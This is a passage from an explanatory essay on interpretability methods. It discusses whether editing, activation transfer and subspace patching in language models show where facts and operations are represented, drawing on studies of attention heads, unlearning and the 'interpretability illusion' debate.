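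Hase and colleagues studied MLP layers, but edits to attention heads raise the same problem. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find the 16 heads, out of a model's 1,024, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, 16 random heads often did as well. Editing a single randomly chosen head was enough in 5 of 24 draws, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

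### Replies, and facts planted in known weights

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is the choice of location, not localisation itself. They argue that causal tracing favours the components that extract a fact, because it measures only the effect on the output. They instead edited the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's vector. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these MLPs by looking for the layers where probe accuracy rises fastest.

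The researchers edited three models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sports, then retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten facts when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose where to edit, but only about 20 percent when they had edited the MLPs that look up the fact. The location mattered less when the edits associated all the players of one sport with golf.

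This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because they measured whether an edit works immediately, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether it lasts. An edit can block one way of retrieving a fact and still leave the fact in the weights.

In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true location of a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, therefore planted personal details of invented people in two models. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5 percent of most of the weights, chosen separately for that group. They then tested whether methods for removing knowledge mainly changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, while a method given the correct location scored 0.915, yet the first suppressed the addresses almost as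 well as the second. After further training on other people's details, the model edited using the correct location also leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details, the two methods held up equally well under this further training.

Facts that a model learns in normal training may be less scattered than these, so other methods might locate them better. But the experiment confirms that a model can stop producing a fact even when most of the changes are in the wrong weights.

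### Testing one entry instead of a whole head

Reading the weights can reveal functions that ablation and attention scores miss. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva's method identified all three name movers and 21 other name-copying heads, including six of the backup heads that are hard to find by removing one head at a time. Reading the weights can also distinguish heads with similar attention patterns. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads that attend to the previous token and finds that most of their output-value matrices are no more alike than random ones.

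Showing that a model uses a stored fact would still require an intervention, and a more precise one than zeroing the head. A researcher could remove a single entry from the table. If $e$ is the embedding of "France", $u$ is the unembedding direction of "Paris" and $W = W_V W_O$, then

$$W' = W - \frac{e\,W u}{|e|^2\,|u|^2}\; e^\top u^\top$$

sets that entry to zero and barely affects tokens whose embeddings have little in common with that of "France". The head could still copy "Paris" from another position. If the model then failed to name the capital of France but still copied "Paris" from a prompt, the stored mapping would be the likely reason. Making equally large changes to other entries and other heads would provide a control. Because many heads can hold the same fact, the researcher would probably have to remove the entry from all of them at once, and a lack of effect from changing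 only one head would say little.

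## Moving a head's activity to another prompt: a stricter test of what it carries

A researcher can test what a head's output carries by copying it into a different prompt, whereas editing one entry in the head's weights would test what the head stores. If the output carries an instruction to add, the model should add even when the prompt is a subtraction problem. Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues built from the outputs of several heads, can carry a task into a new prompt. But Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this test on attention heads that had passed three easier ones, and none clearly passed it.

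### A ladder of four tests

Quirke arranges the evidence about a head's role in four steps.

1. Removing the head makes the model worse at the task.
2. A probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. After the researcher removes the head, restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Moving the output into a prompt that requires a different computation makes the model perform the original computation there.

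A hypothetical head shows how the first three can hold without the fourth. It writes (5, 1) in addition prompts and (5, −1) in subtraction prompts. Later layers can't do any arithmetic without the 5, but they don't use the second coordinate. Zeroing the head makes the answers wrong, restoring its output corrects them, and a probe can read the operation from the second coordinate. But moving (5, 1) into a subtraction prompt doesn't change the answer.

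If the head wrote (5, 0) for both operations, removing it would do just as much harm, but a probe of its output could not be used to distinguish the operations. The third step can also fail on its own, depending on where the researcher restores the output. Restoring it at every position undoes the removal, so the repair is certain. Restoring it only while the model reads the prompt, or only while it produces the answer, is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head in layer 23 worsens arithmetic performance by 0.259 nats. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repairs 2 percent of this damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repairs all of it. This head seems to help the model produce the answer rather than recognise which operation to perform.

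### Clock arithmetic in Qwen

Quirke's most instructive case uses questions about what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time. Quirke zeroed each head at every position and looked for heads whose removal hurt these clock questions more than any other kind of question. Removing the top five together lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats.

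The leading head is the first head in the first layer. Restoring its output at prompt positions repairs 82 percent of the damage from removing that head alone, compared with 6 percent at answer positions. For the set of five heads, the figures are 72 percent at prompt positions and 48 percent at answer positions.

Quirke then moved the leading head's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. For example, the source prompt might ask for the time two hours after 5:00, and the target prompt for the time two hours before it. The log probability of the source prompt's answer, 7:00 in this example, rose by 1.209 nats, so its probability more than tripled. Without a control, this increase is not good evidence that the head carries addition.

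In the control, the source and target prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways. Moving the head's output raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats. The operation can't explain this rise, because it was the same in both prompts. The rise was also at least as large as the one in the main experiment, so none of that experiment's rise is left to attribute to addition. Moving the outputs of all five heads gave the same result, since the rise was 1.328 nats in the main experiment and 1.600 in the control.

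Wrong answers of other kinds rose too, including impossible times. Quirke concludes that the head's output carries broad information about the source prompt. Part of the effect could also be a general loss of confidence. The published figures imply that the target's correct answer fell by about 0.28 nats on average. If it started at a probability of 90 percent, it would fall to 68 percent, and if the other answers kept their relative proportions, each would rise by 1.16 nats. That is nearly the whole effect, without any transfer of addition. (On prompts where the model was less confident to begin with, the rise would be much smaller.)

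Broad transfer is also unsurprising because the head is in the first layer, where heads read only the embeddings of individual tokens. The head can copy information about the word "after" to a later position, but the model hasn't computed anything with that word yet.

### How much the failed transfers rule out

The table gives results for six heads that passed the first three steps by Quirke's criteria. The last column shows the change in the log probability of the source prompt's answer.

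| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, properties of digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
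| Mistral, comparing numbers | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | +0.126 |

The Mistral dates head behaves much like the invented one. For the last head in the table, the real transfer increased the source answer's advantage over the correct answer by 0.236 nats, but a control that kept the same relation increased it slightly more, by 0.279 nats.

The full test with controls covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. Each task has only 25 items in fixed templates, and these transfer results have no confidence intervals. So although the addition prompts show no advantage over the control, the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 is not evidence that the control has the larger effect.

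A transfer could also fail because the method is too weak to show what a head carries. To check this, Quirke added a function vector for comparing numbers to Qwen prompts that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 26.7 to 80 percent. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly called for the opposite comparison. This is a serious limitation for the clock experiment, which used the second kind of prompt. Its target prompt still contains the word "before", which every other head can read. A vector that can carry a task failed under these conditions, so a head that carries addition might fail too.

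Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. A compact state in the residual stream carried the choice of operation in only one of three training runs. In that run, shifting the state switched the operation 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. This shows that shifting a residual-stream state can override an explicit instruction in a tiny model, but not that changing an attention head's activity can do so in a large one.

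In another experiment, Qwen had to add or subtract two numbers and then multiply the result by a third. A probe could easily read from the residual stream whether the first step was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The true success rate could still be as high as 10.9 percent, and for one of the two switches the intervention hardly affected the output.

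Quirke therefore concludes only that no tested head met all four criteria, which leaves open whether the models have a transferable state. Sion (2026) makes the same distinction in *Before the Choice*, which searches for signs that language models represent options they don't choose. A failed search shows the limits of one method on the cases tested, but doesn't establish that the information is absent.

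### When a transfer succeeds

Controls matter just as much when moving a head's output does change the answer. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used pairs of phrases, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child. In each of 14 models, they found ten heads whose outputs changed the moral verdict when copied from one phrase to the other.

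These ten heads carry something about good and bad in general, which a test on moral pairs alone would not have shown. They accounted for as large a share of the total effect when the phrases differed in prudence, manners, beauty or quality of evidence as when they differed morally. The share for moral pairs divided by the share for these other pairs was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 when it didn't.

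Researchers often patch only the component of an activation along a single direction, as Gupta and Shenk did for the time horizon. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this also carries a risk, because the patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units whose output always equals its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but changing it would change the output. Unit 3 passes the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and replaces the hidden activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes units 1 and 2, with the component from the input 5. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).

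| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1, patched | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 | |

The output changes to 5, as it would if the patched direction carried the input. But the patch creates a new route to the output by combining unit 1, which only correlates with the input, and unit 2, which never varies in normal use.

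Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. Part of the signal guiding the name movers is whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers trained one direction to carry this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

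| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means the name movers' queries.) The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that edits to a model's weights can use similar dormant routes, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that causal tracing did not identify.

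### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these results are facts about how networks arrange information, not illusions. They apply the test in the table's second row to the small network's unit 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction would be illusory too.

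This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. But the same is true of the direction that mixes units 1 and 2, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the test separates the two directions there.

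Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share such a signal, so a shift of around 50 percent from one of them is significant even if the answer rarely changes. Patching the whole MLP doesn't help, which seems a stronger reason to doubt that the MLP carries the signal.

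In the reply, Wu and colleagues also trained a direction on each head of layer 8 separately, and no single head could switch the answer. But a direction in the layer's combined attention output switched it about 48 percent of the time. Transfer can therefore fail for every head in a layer when tested separately, even when the heads carry the signal together.

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also looks for groups of directions that vary almost independently, so that combining values from two prompts is less likely to create an unnatural activation. Quirke's main experiments moved whole head outputs, so they couldn't separate two parts of one output.

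### Does the clock head represent addition?

On the most permissive view, a head represents whatever a simple probe can read from its output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take decodability seriously because if a linear probe can read some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. They don't consider decodability sufficient for representation.

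By this standard, the clock heads represent something about the task. Probes on the combined output of each set of five Qwen heads identified the kind of task with 77 to 91 percent accuracy. But output that identifies a clock question doesn't necessarily indicate whether to add or subtract. Quirke also found that probes worked as well on randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so by this standard a great many heads would represent the task.

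Philosophers usually require a representation to do more than carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. A state is a representation only if the system's later operations also depend on what the state is about. Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, similarly requires internal states to have an exploitable relation to the world and to take part in processes that serve some task.

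Harding turns the three criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation into experiments. A successful probe establishes that an activation carries information about a property. To establish use, a researcher has to remove what *every* successful probe could read about the property, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and find that performance drops. Misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. For example, BERT might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that a representation can be false, whereas information is always true.

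The clock head may meet the information criterion, at least for information about the kind of task. But as with the capital heads, removing the whole head doesn't show that the model uses any particular information in it. Quirke's transfer experiment comes closer to testing the last two criteria together. It moves an addition state into a subtraction prompt to try to make the head misrepresent the operation. If later layers used the head's information about the operation, they should treat the problem as addition, and the addition answer should gain more than in the control. It didn't, so there is no good evidence yet that this head represents addition in Harding's sense.

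### Is transfer too strict?

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, but Yetman gives a reason to require transfer. A map of Toronto should help its owner travel between any two points in the city, and likewise a representation of addition should be useful in more than one prompt.

A state's effect may depend on its context, so an experiment can fail because the researcher has the wrong idea of what the state carries. In GPT-2 small, the position signal from "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" directs the name movers to the first name. Moved into a sentence that begins "John and Mary", the same signal favours "John". A researcher who expected it to carry the name "Mary" would call this a failed transfer, although the signal did carry a position.

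Context is a harder problem when later layers compare the outputs of several heads. Suppose those layers add when head A's output is larger than head B's and subtract when it is smaller.

| | Head A | Head B | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | 7 | 5 | Add |
| Target prompt | 8 | 10 | Subtract |
| Target, with A moved | 7 | 10 | Subtract |
| Target, with A and B moved | 7 | 5 | Add |

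Head A's output helps determine the operation, but moving it has an effect only when the other head's output is moved too. In the clock experiment, moving five heads wasn't enough, though the relevant group could be larger. But a researcher can't enlarge the group indefinitely, because moving the model's entire state would trivially transfer the operation and reveal nothing about any particular head.

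Whether transfer is too strict a test therefore depends on the claim. Claiming that a head carries a reusable instruction to add requires showing that the instruction works in other prompts. The narrower claim that a head represents the operation within clock questions can be tested without transfer, by removing just the difference between "before" and "after" from the head's output and checking whether the model starts to confuse the two. Quirke's experiments don't include this test.
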